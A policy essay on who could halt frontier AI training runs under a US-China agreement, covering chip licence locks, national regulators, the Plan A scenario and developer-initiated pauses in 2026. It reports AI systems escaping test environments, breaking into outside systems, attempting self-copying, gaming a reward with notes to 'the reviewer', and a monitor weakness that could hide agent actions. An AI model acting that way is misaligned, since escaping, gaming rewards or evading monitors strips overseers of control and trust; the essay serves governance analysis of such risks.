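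Neither country would trust a licence mechanism that the other designed. China is already suspicious of the tracking capabilities of Nvidia's hardware, according to Esposito and Sergi (2026) in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*. A hidden flaw in the mechanism could let its designer shut down chips in ways the agreement did not allow, or exempt its own chips from shutdown.

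One answer is to put two guarantee processors in each device, one made by each side, and lock the device if the processors disagree. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the total, which they consider bearable. But it would give each side another way to stop the other's chips, since a secret trigger in one processor would be enough to make the two disagree.

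Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 altered devices into production and inspectors took apart one in every thousand devices, chosen at random, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device. Aarne and Petrie propose adding cameras, resident observers and random delivery of chips to customers, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several safeguards at once.

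Existing chips are a further difficulty. Petrie and Aarne consider retrofitting them or changing only their firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware. A firmware lock could be ready soonest, but it could also be the easiest for an owner who controls the building to remove.

### Unequal dependence

The United States already has some power over Chinese training that China lacks over American training. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. America's friends also control much of the supply chain. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 80% to 90% of the world's most advanced chips and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines needed to print the finest circuits. American Compass lobbies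 for a strong industrial policy, but these facts are not controversial. Washington therefore needs the help of Taiwan and the Netherlands to cut off supply.

Refusing to sell new chips does not stop a training run on chips already delivered. In the example, an export ban would not affect A's last month of training but would make its next run smaller. Supply restrictions could still punish a state that ignored a legal order to suspend, if it expected to need more chips.

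Rented chips are different, because a data centre can cut off a customer within minutes. China gets about two-fifths of its AI computing power from rented chips abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, an article on the American export rule of November 2026. Washington may already have something close to a technical suspension right over that share. It could order an American cloud company to end a job, or threaten a Malaysian one with the loss of future chips.

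The November rule restricts those rentals, which also shrinks the part of China's training that Washington could plausibly interrupt. The same article warns that the rule might move the rentals from Malaysia to northern Virginia. That would be a failure of export policy, but the rented chips would then be in the United States, where an American official could have them switched off.

China's dependence on foreign chips may be falling. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of the domestic market for AI servers this year, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%. However, a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing claimed that China had no plans to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H200 for two years. Both can be true if China is buying mostly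 Chinese chips because it cannot get enough of the better foreign ones. The domestic market share also probably leaves out machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The United States, in turn, depends on China for minerals. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Beijing's export controls on rare earths frightened the Trump administration into a technological détente. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* likewise describes China's retaliation in the 2025 trade war as massive and effective. A mineral embargo would not stop an American training run either, but Beijing could use one to retaliate if Washington used its power over chips.

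Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. Chip sales and rented computing are the obvious things to throttle.

The argument best explains how talks might begin. A country that expects its rival to slow it down anyway gives up less by agreeing to a mutual slowdown. The Trump administration has tried something similar on a small scale. Bessent spent months pressing for the November rule and got it hours before he left for the talks in Shenzhen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). China has not publicly offered any limit on training in return.

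The threat may not last, partly because it encourages China to replace foreign chips faster. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) argues that current controls already let key technology leak to China while weakening American companies' incentive to invest. Washington has also not decided what the controls are for. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between using the controls as leverage in bargaining and enforcing them strictly, and predicts something in between. Chinese negotiators will concede little for relief from restrictions that they expect to evade, or for a promise of relief that they expect the next administration to break.

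If the threat did produce a deal, its terms would still have to address the imbalance. Suppose both countries got an equal legal right to suspend runs, but Washington kept its power over chip supply. Washington could then restrict chips to punish China for ignoring an American order, or for issuing an order that Washington disliked, while China would have to rely on minerals and trade to enforce its own orders.

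Shared keys would correct much of this, because American chips in American buildings would need China's signature too. They would also let Beijing shut off about 16 times as much computing power as Washington could. It is hard to imagine Congress accepting that. House members have been seeking more control over AI chips, and in January 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would let Congress block individual export licences for advanced chips bound for foreign adversaries.

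### Coercion

The most serious objection to a unilateral right is that its holder can use it for any purpose. B could stop A's best run during a dispute over tariffs and claim to be worried about safety. Even an honest B might tolerate much less risk than A, and A would have to accept B's judgement.

Supporters can reply that A would do the same to B. The trade conflict of 2025 gives this some support, because the United States and China each found that the other could hurt it. They escalated their restrictions rapidly and then negotiated to remove many of them, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026).

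But according to the same article, Washington then refrained from imposing new controls or sanctions in response to Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. A government that holds back after being spied on might also hold back after reading an alarming test report. Fear of retaliation would prevent some justified stops as well as some wrongful ones.

Retaliation also works less well when one side has more to lose. If each country stopped all of the other's frontier runs, the United States would have far more idle hardware. China would lose something too, because its laboratories learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. If China cynically ordered a stop to an American run,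 it would therefore gain less time than the stop lasted.

In an article written during the Biden administration, Castro objects to a version in which the United States alone would issue the licences. He notes that American officials worry about China disabling cars and port cranes in the United States, and that other countries would feel the same about computers that Washington could shut down. Even close allies might refuse such chips, and American manufacturers would lose sales to foreign competitors. A mutual system answers the charge of hypocrisy but does little for Germany or India, whose chips might need permission from two foreign governments instead of one.

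An agreement could require both countries' signatures for the largest training centres in the United States and China, while letting chips in other countries run with a licence from any one of several states. This would protect third countries from coercion by either power. But American and Chinese developers could then move their training to those countries, so the agreement would have to limit the size of runs there.

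### Civilian computing

Hospitals, banks and chatbots may use the same kind of chip as a training run. If B refused licences for a whole data centre, it might shut down services for people who had nothing to do with the model it feared. This would make the threat more damaging and an honest government more reluctant to carry it out.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a minimum level of computing that no signer can withdraw. A chip whose licence lapsed would still work in a small group of machines with slow connections between them. It could also run certain programs that the signers had permanently approved, including some finished AI models. They compare this minimum to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very difficult to build into the first generation of devices.

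Such a fallback would have to exclude the checkpoint that prompted the stop, or A could keep using the model. It would also have to apply only to small groups of chips, because a restricted mode that let a thousand connected machines keep training would not really suspend the run.

### Stolen keys

The danger is that A would steal B's private key and sign B's part of the licence. B might find out only when it refused to sign and A's run kept going. A thief could not use the key alone to shut down A's chips.

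If a fire or an attack destroyed every copy of B's key, B could no longer sign anything, and all the chips that needed its signature would lock when their licences ran out. Backups reduce this risk but give a thief more copies to target. Replacing the key would also be awkward, because every chip stores the old public key and B would ordinarily have to approve the change with the key it had just lost.

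Each state could divide its key among several officials so that no one person could use or steal the whole key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each key in a tamper-resistant device that numbers everything it signs. They propose this mainly to catch a signer who secretly approves two conflicting versions of the rules, but a gap in the numbers would also reveal unreported licences. The numbering would not reveal a signature that A made elsewhere with a stolen copy of the key.

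### Chips outside the system

B can stop a run by withholding its signature only if the chips require one. A could keep older chips without the lock, make new ones in secret, or report a shipment as lost and send it to a hidden building. At the speeds used earlier, A would need only about 800 chips to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A run 100 times larger would need 80,000 chips for the same period and would be much harder to hide.

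Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of existing chips, based partly on manufacturers' sales records, and recall some of the chips to add the lock. Intelligence agencies would look for unexplained buildings and for researchers who suddenly changed their habits. If chips with the lock went missing, the signers could refuse to renew their licences, so A would gain very little by falsely reporting a lost shipment. These measures would not find every chip, but they might keep the hidden stock small enough that a secret run would be far behind the largest open ones.

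A worse case is that A finds a way to break the lock on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign licences for B, and B's chips would stop while A's kept running. The shared keys that B accepted for its own protection would give A a much bigger lead than ordinary cheating would.

Aarne and Petrie's model of when states keep an agreement shows how much this matters. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and count both catastrophe and losing the race as 0. The expected value of cheating first is then

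V = W × (1 − d) × p

where W is the value of winning the race, d the chance that an open race ends in catastrophe and p the chance that the first cheat goes on to win if it does not. Cooperation is stable while V is below 1. With their example values of W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, it remains stable as long as p is below about 0.74.

If B can respond quickly to cheating, p might be 0.55. V is then 0.74, so A would not gain by cheating. If A can also lock B's chips, p might rise to 0.9, which makes V about 1.2. A would then do better by cheating unless it put the chance of catastrophe above 26%. The values of p are guesses and the model is admittedly crude, but the danger it identifies is real.

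One paper concludes that agreements based on verification are probably more stable than agreements enforced by chips, because the victim of cheating can respond at once. The same reasoning favours a legal suspension right over a technical one. With a legal right, if B discovers that A has been training in secret, B can restart its own suspended runs that day without A's signature.

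## Each government stops only the runs on its own territory

Even if B has a legal right to stop A's run, A's government still has to order the developer to stop. Under the simplest agreement, each government would also decide whether to suspend the runs on its own territory, and the others could only check that it was following the common rules.

### The case for national control

A government can already stop a run on its territory by force. Its police can enter a data centre, its courts can jail a manager who ignores an order, and it can have the electricity cut off. An international body or a rival government would have to rely on the host government for all of this, so even people who want someone else to decide when to suspend runs have reason to support creating a national suspension power.

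Governments also give up less under national control, since no leader has to halt a national project on a foreigner's orders. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar division of work, in which each member state criminalises the banned acts and prosecutes its own offenders, while international inspectors check what the state has declared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends combining national regulation of AI with international inspection, and points out that the chemical, pharmaceutical and defence industries already operate under comparable arrangements.

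Developers might also prefer this arrangement, because a company that thinks its government stopped a safe run can sue in domestic courts and perhaps recover its losses. Neither of MIRI's drafts offers developers as much.

The other governments have an easier job when they only have to verify that a rule was followed. If the rule forbids runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, B can estimate a run's total compute. If the rule requires a run to stop when the model fails an agreed test, B can check that A's regulator ran the test and acted on the result. But rules written in advance won't cover every alarming result. They would miss a copying attempt in a badly built test, for example. In such cases, A's government has to use its own judgement, and B has to accept its decision.

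The host government has a stake in that judgement, because most of the gain from a successful run goes to its own country, while a model that escaped control could do harm anywhere. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States and 17% in China, so if either government counted only its own citizens' losses, it would ignore most of the damage. Still, its own citizens would be among the victims, and a government that believed the danger was real would have enough reason to stop the run. National control is most likely to fail when the host does not believe the warning, or believes it but expects a rival to take the same risk soon.

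### Plan A

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in July 2026 under the name Plan A. It is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleagues give something like this scenario a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him.

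Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes how the two governments trace the world's existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centres that both countries' auditors can inspect. The governments expect to find about 98.5% of these chips. New chips go only to licensed customers. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models, but under a limit on how capable the models may be, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount.

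Within that ceiling, each country regulates its own companies and can see what companies in the other countries are doing. There is no global regulator. American auditors at a Chinese company's data centre can therefore report on a run, but the Chinese regulator decides whether to stop it.

They would have plenty to report. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, separates data centres that only run approved models from those where companies may train new ones. In the second group, monitors from both governments make sure each company keeps a full record of its work. Nearly all of this record becomes public, except the parameters and some of the data. Anyone can buy computing time there, follow a run's progress and experiment on its checkpoints.

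This would help A and B a great deal. B's scientists could take the checkpoint that tried to copy itself, fix the test and run it again within days. If the behaviour disappeared, B would probably drop its complaint. If it persisted, A's officials could no longer blame the test, and they would have to explain their decision to both B and their own scientists.

But to keep the decision, A would have to give up most of its secrets. The supplement estimates very roughly that 67% of new algorithms would leak to secret projects under this much openness, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites and could not leave. It argues that the leaks are acceptable because bad regulation is a greater concern than secret projects. It also predicts, probably correctly, that the leading AI companies and much of the American executive branch would oppose the idea.

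Plan A does not really tie the power to territory, either. It puts America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the rival could easily destroy them if the deal collapsed. If an American company in Mongolia ignored an order from Washington, Washington would need the Mongolian police to enforce it. Rented chips raise the same difficulty today, since a Chinese developer may train a model in Malaysia on chips owned by an American company. An agreement that gives the power to "the host" has to specify whether that means the country where the chips are, the owner's country or the developer's country. Otherwise all three governments might claim the right to suspend the same run, or each might leave it to the others.

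### When the regulators disagree

The scenario contains a dispute much like the one between A and B. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its release. The technique could be very valuable, but regulators rely on studying a model before it is used, and such a model might pick up dangerous skills afterwards. The Chinese regulators see no problem, but the American regulators and outside assessors want a ban. The American president calls Xi, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi agrees to a ban provided the United States adopts one too.

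The project summarizes the procedure more plainly, in a line that hardlyworking1 quotes approvingly in *Executive summary*. If one country dislikes what another is doing, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it." *Total research transparency would be nice* calls openness the main mechanism for producing Plan A's rules. On this view, argument and pressure will lead to reasonable rules once everybody can see the research.

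*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is only half of an agreement, because it covers in detail how each country could wreck the other's computing power but includes almost nothing on how they would settle a dispute first. Agreements are usually meant to replace some bargaining with procedure, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was. A government will want to know the procedure before it signs an agreement that exposes its economy to a rival. The critique also suggests that the gap is probably not accidental, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

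Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better one. He argued that even without it, countries that can see each other's research and handle disputes case by case are better off than they are now. He is probably right, but the present situation is easy to improve on. The critic's point matters most for a run already under way. The two presidents could argue about a research method for a month with little harm, provided that nobody used it in the meantime, but A's run would finish while they argued about it.

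A modest fix would be to require the host to pause a run for, say, ten days whenever another party formally objected, and then let the host decide whether to resume it. This would give both sides time to rerun the test. It would also give B a brief unilateral right to suspend A's runs, with some of the risk of abuse that such a right carries.

### What existing law allows

National control depends on someone in each country having the power to interrupt a run, but the main existing laws mostly concern models that companies have already released.

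The European Union comes closest to having the power to stop a run. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so the Commission may hear of a run in time to interrupt it.

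It is doubtful that the Commission could order the interruption. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission might argue that stopping a run is one way to reduce a systemic risk, particularly if the run is adding skills to a model already on sale. A developer would answer that the unfinished version is still in development. The courts would have to settle the dispute, probably after the run had ended.

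California's law on frontier models requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives no one the power to halt training. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to have a way to shut everything down, including training, in place before they began a run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

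No US federal law requires a licence for training runs. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supplies, to make developers report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act might also let the government stop runs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that it lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities needed for national defence. A government that directed enough domestic chips to its own project could in effect ban frontier training by anyone else in the country. That would be a blunt way to suspend one run, and the developer would sue.

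China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They let regulators suspend such a service but do not cover companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public. No published Chinese rule seems to provide for halting a training run.

Chinese officials need a specific rule less than American officials do. In November 2020 they summoned the managers of Ant Group, a financial technology company, and its record share sale was suspended the next day, two days before trading was due to begin. A similar summons would probably stop a training run just as quickly. But other governments would find it hard to rely on a power exercised through private conversations, because they cannot read its terms and might never learn that Chinese officials had decided not to use it.

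It is also unclear whom B should call. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, about nine American agencies and offices, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, have some part in frontier AI, but none is clearly in charge of testing models or deciding on their release. China has at least as many bodies with a stake in frontier AI and no evaluator with clear authority over its risks. An agreement would have to require each party to name one office with the legal power to stop a run.

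Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match it. He expects slower progress in America to slow China as well, since Chinese laboratories learn a lot from American ones. A domestic suspension power would be a natural part of that first step, and Congress could create it without waiting for a treaty.

### Eighteen days in June

The American order against two Anthropic models is the clearest recent evidence of how a government uses such powers. On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on AI that began to set up a voluntary, classified process for evaluating frontier models, mainly for their use in cyberattacks. Ten days later, his administration took the much more forceful step of issuing the order against the Anthropic models.

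On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed letter", which under export law tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026).

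American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also applied within the country. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees and the citizens of allied countries, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

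The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that export law governs transfers of sensitive technology, and that Lutnick had applied it to the mere use of a model. Lawyers doubted that the law reached that far. Before a court could rule on the question, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes as an 18-day standoff.

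The case supports part of the argument for national control. A minister acted within days of a model's launch, and the company obeyed almost at once, even though the legal basis was shaky. No international procedure in the published drafts has that much force behind it. The case also suggests governments are willing to act against their own leading companies.

The way Lutnick did it is less encouraging. He meant to keep the models from foreigners, but his order took them from everybody. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, so it was easy to suspect that the order had as much to do with a bad relationship as with the models. That suspicion may be unfair, but the order came in a secret letter, so Anthropic's customers and other outsiders could not judge Lutnick's evidence. The company did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe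 releases, but it asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The order controlled access, so Anthropic's American staff could presumably have kept training both models. Yet few AI laboratories could work normally if their foreign researchers lost access to a model. A minister who sent the same kind of letter about a half-trained checkpoint might slow the run badly without any legal power to suspend it.

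This case doesn't show that a government would stop a run for another country's benefit. Lutnick's order protected an American lead, in the sense that it kept an American technology out of foreign hands. B needs A's government to give up a lead, or at least risk one, based on evidence that A's officials may not find convincing.

### Who decides inside the government

A minister can act quickly and draw on a whole department, but usually has other goals too. Lutnick's department promotes American exports and administers the controls on chips, so a decision about one model easily becomes part of a larger negotiation.

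ControlAI, a campaign group, wants independent national regulators instead. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and would have each country license large training runs through such a regulator. In a later brief for governments, the group argues that the companies' own promises are not enough because they are voluntary. A specialised regulator would also learn from each case, unlike a minister who deals with one emergency a year.

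The weak point is the assumption that the regulator will stay independent for twenty years, or five American presidential terms. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, even though a 1935 Supreme Court decision had protected commissioners from removal without good cause. In China, no state agency is independent of the Communist Party. An agreement therefore could not rely on an independent regulator in China, and the American regulator might lose its independence.

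Independence from the companies may be just as hard to secure. Plan A's supplement observes that the only experts with the latest information often work for the firms under review. It proposes making the evidence public. If outside scientists, judges and voters can see the same evidence as the regulator, they have a better chance of judging whether the regulator is punishing a company it dislikes or the company is complaining about a fair decision. Rival companies would also have a strong incentive to point out a competitor's recklessness, but they would be poor guides to whether the whole industry should slow down.

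A court is unlikely to notice that a run has become dangerous, because judges wait for somebody to bring them a case. It is better at reviewing a stop that someone else has ordered. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order before they hear the other side, and it normally lapses after 14 days. In the example, that would be enough time to repair the test, and a wrongful stop of that length would do limited damage. Judicial review in China would reassure the developer less, and it would hardly reassure foreign governments.

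The head of government can weigh a run against everything else, including relations with B, and nobody in the state can easily ignore an order to stop it. In Plan A's dispute over continual learning, the presidents settle the matter only after the regulators have failed to. Leaving the decision to heads of government is probably unavoidable as a last resort, but doing so routinely would turn every odd test result into a diplomatic incident. It would also give the decision to the person most likely to be accused of losing the race.

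In a country with working courts, the best combination is probably a regulator who can suspend a run immediately and a judge who reviews the order within two weeks. The head of government could also order a stop but could not cancel the regulator's. A head of government who wanted the run to continue would have to persuade the judge, just as the developer would. B could trust A's decisions more under this rule, because A's head of government, the official under the most pressure to keep racing, could not restart the run alone.

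The developer's own evaluators may notice the danger before any of these officials, even when they have no authority to order a stop.

### If the host refuses

Suppose A's regulator finds the result of the repaired test tolerable and lets the run go on, while B still thinks the run could be catastrophic. B can publish its evidence and hope that A's scientists and allies take its side. It can restrict trade, chips or minerals, or restart any run it had stopped at home. These steps might influence A's next decision, but they would rarely work within the month that is left. Leaving the agreement would take even longer if it required notice, and would free B's developers as well as punish A's.

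Plan A gives B a far more drastic option, which it calls mutual assured compute destruction. Each country's chips need regular "continue" messages from the other, like the operating licences described earlier, and the new data centres are within reach of the rival's forces. In the scenario, if the deal dissolves, the United States and Canada move to seize China's data centres in Canada, and China destroys its own computers to prevent their capture. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed. The main purpose is to destroy the computing power both sides have added since the deal began, so that a new race would not start from a much higher level.

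In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that either side would destroy the other's computers. He argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons counts against the plan. Fear of retaliation keeps a nuclear power from launching first. In Plan A, the same fear would keep B from destroying A's computers, but the plan depends on A believing that B would do it.

The difficulty is easy to put in numbers. Let q be B's estimate of the chance that A's run ends in catastrophe, L what a catastrophe would cost B, and K what B would lose when its own data centres went too. Even if the destruction removed the danger completely, B would gain from it only when

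q × L > K

If the odd test result leads B to set q at 5%, K has to be less than a twentieth of L. K may be that small in the first years of the deal. But Davidson notes that B would later also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry to keep A from quickly rebuilding, and by then the two countries would be destroying most of their physical economies. B would need to be far more certain of the danger than one failed test could make it.

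He adds that B might need days to detect a violation and agree on a response, and that A could use those days to copy its best model elsewhere. One of his suggestions is to let highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable when a violation is flagrant, but it would be terrifying in a case like the copying attempt, where competent people read the same result differently.

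Other critics think the threat would be dangerous even if nobody meant to use it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that valuable and deliberately vulnerable data centres would tempt each side to seize or sabotage them first, especially during a false alarm. He also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land rather than countries with their own interests. Both would have foreign forces ready to fight over data centres on their territory.

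Without any such arrangement, B could still try to sabotage the run. This is the threat behind the 2025 deterrence proposal mentioned earlier, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). States would probably begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. The proposal recommends that states make these steps clear to each other in advance and build their data centres far from cities, so that a confrontation is less likely to become a war.

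Sabotage is a poor substitute for an order to suspend. Because training can resume from a checkpoint, an attack that cuts the power for a day delays the run by roughly a day. To stop the run for a month, B would have to keep attacking, destroy a large number of chips or corrupt the checkpoints. Corrupting the checkpoints might add to the danger, since A could end up with a model that had learned something nobody intended.

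An open order can tell the developer what it must fix before training resumes, but B could attach conditions to a covert attack only by admitting to it. A might mistake the attack for an accident and carry on, or recognise it and retaliate against B's own data centres. Being able to sabotage the run is more useful to B than actually doing so, since A's government has more reason to listen to B's objections if it knows that B could damage the run anyway.

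## The developer or an evaluator inside it decides

In the example of A and B, the developer's staff learn of the copying attempt first. Both governments hear about it later, perhaps only because the developer tells them. An agreement could therefore leave the suspension power with the developer, either alone or with outside evaluators working in its offices. This is roughly the current arrangement, and the leading American companies paused training often enough in 2026 to provide some evidence of how it works.

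### What the developer can see and do

A developer can stop a run faster than any outsider. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system the company introduced after the Hugging Face attack. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A suspicious run should therefore stop about an hour after detection. The monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computation used to run the models it covers.

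Early signs of trouble can be too odd for an outsider to recognise. In February 2026 Anthropic was training its Mythos Preview model by reinforcement learning, in which a developer sets tasks and rewards success. Staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A foreign inspector who saw the same notes would probably have ignored them or stopped the run for weeks.

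Developers can also stop part of a run. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments (tasks together with the software that scores them) faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month. It withdrew more than 10% of those in use and put them back only after fixing them. A government order would more likely have covered the whole run, because officials could not easily have told which environments to remove.

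But the developer is not always the first to notice a problem. OpenAI's agents began trying to escape their test in May, and the company did not detect this for some time, according to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test*. Anthropic's models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, and Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Britain's AI Security Institute discovered one such incident in its own testing. Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

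### The pauses of 2026

Both companies paused some training in the summer, and OpenAI did so again in September.

| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking | Claude models' unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests | A research model's use of a configuration error to reach the internet |
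| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models, and some security tests | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and tests | Apparently, lower-risk training | Tests in which AI agents tried to break out |
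| Length | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Several weeks, and longer for some environments | 11 days |
| Who decided to resume | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |

These companies gave up valuable training time though no one ordered them to. Nolan (2026) counts Anthropic as the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause. OpenAI's September pause looks justified in hindsight. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their test environments and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut frontier training off from the internet before resuming it on 1 October.

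The record is weaker evidence that developers will stop before anything goes wrong. All three pauses followed incidents in which a model had already gone outside its limits, although OpenAI was also reacting to early tests of Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face attack. The copying attempt in A is a harder case because it happened inside a test and might mean nothing. The closest precedent is Anthropic's February rollback, which set the company back three days.

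Each company also set its own conditions for resuming. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted its largest run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI had written those requirements and judged whether it met them. In a pilot review, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), published three weeks after training resumed.

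### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. Anthropic removed this pledge in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. The company argued that if one developer stopped to add safety measures while less careful ones carried on, the world might end up less safe.

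That argument is somewhat persuasive, but it also supports giving the power to someone who can stop every laboratory at once. A company is not really bound by a pledge it can rewrite when competition gets harder, and competition is hardest just when a pause would set the company back most.

Still, Anthropic paused some training six months after it withdrew the pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He may well be sincere, but a foreign government could not rely on that assurance.

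### Evaluators with access to training

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

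Amodei did not propose letting embedded evaluators order a halt. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only taking enough time over safety and having outsiders confirm it. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but those supervisors work for agencies that can issue binding orders. An embedded evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company and later the public.

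He does want a public authority to have stronger powers over finished models. According to The Decoder, he called in an earlier essay for a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks, much as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft. His November essay outlines legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors. Such a limit would restrain training, but it would not necessarily let anyone stop a particular run.

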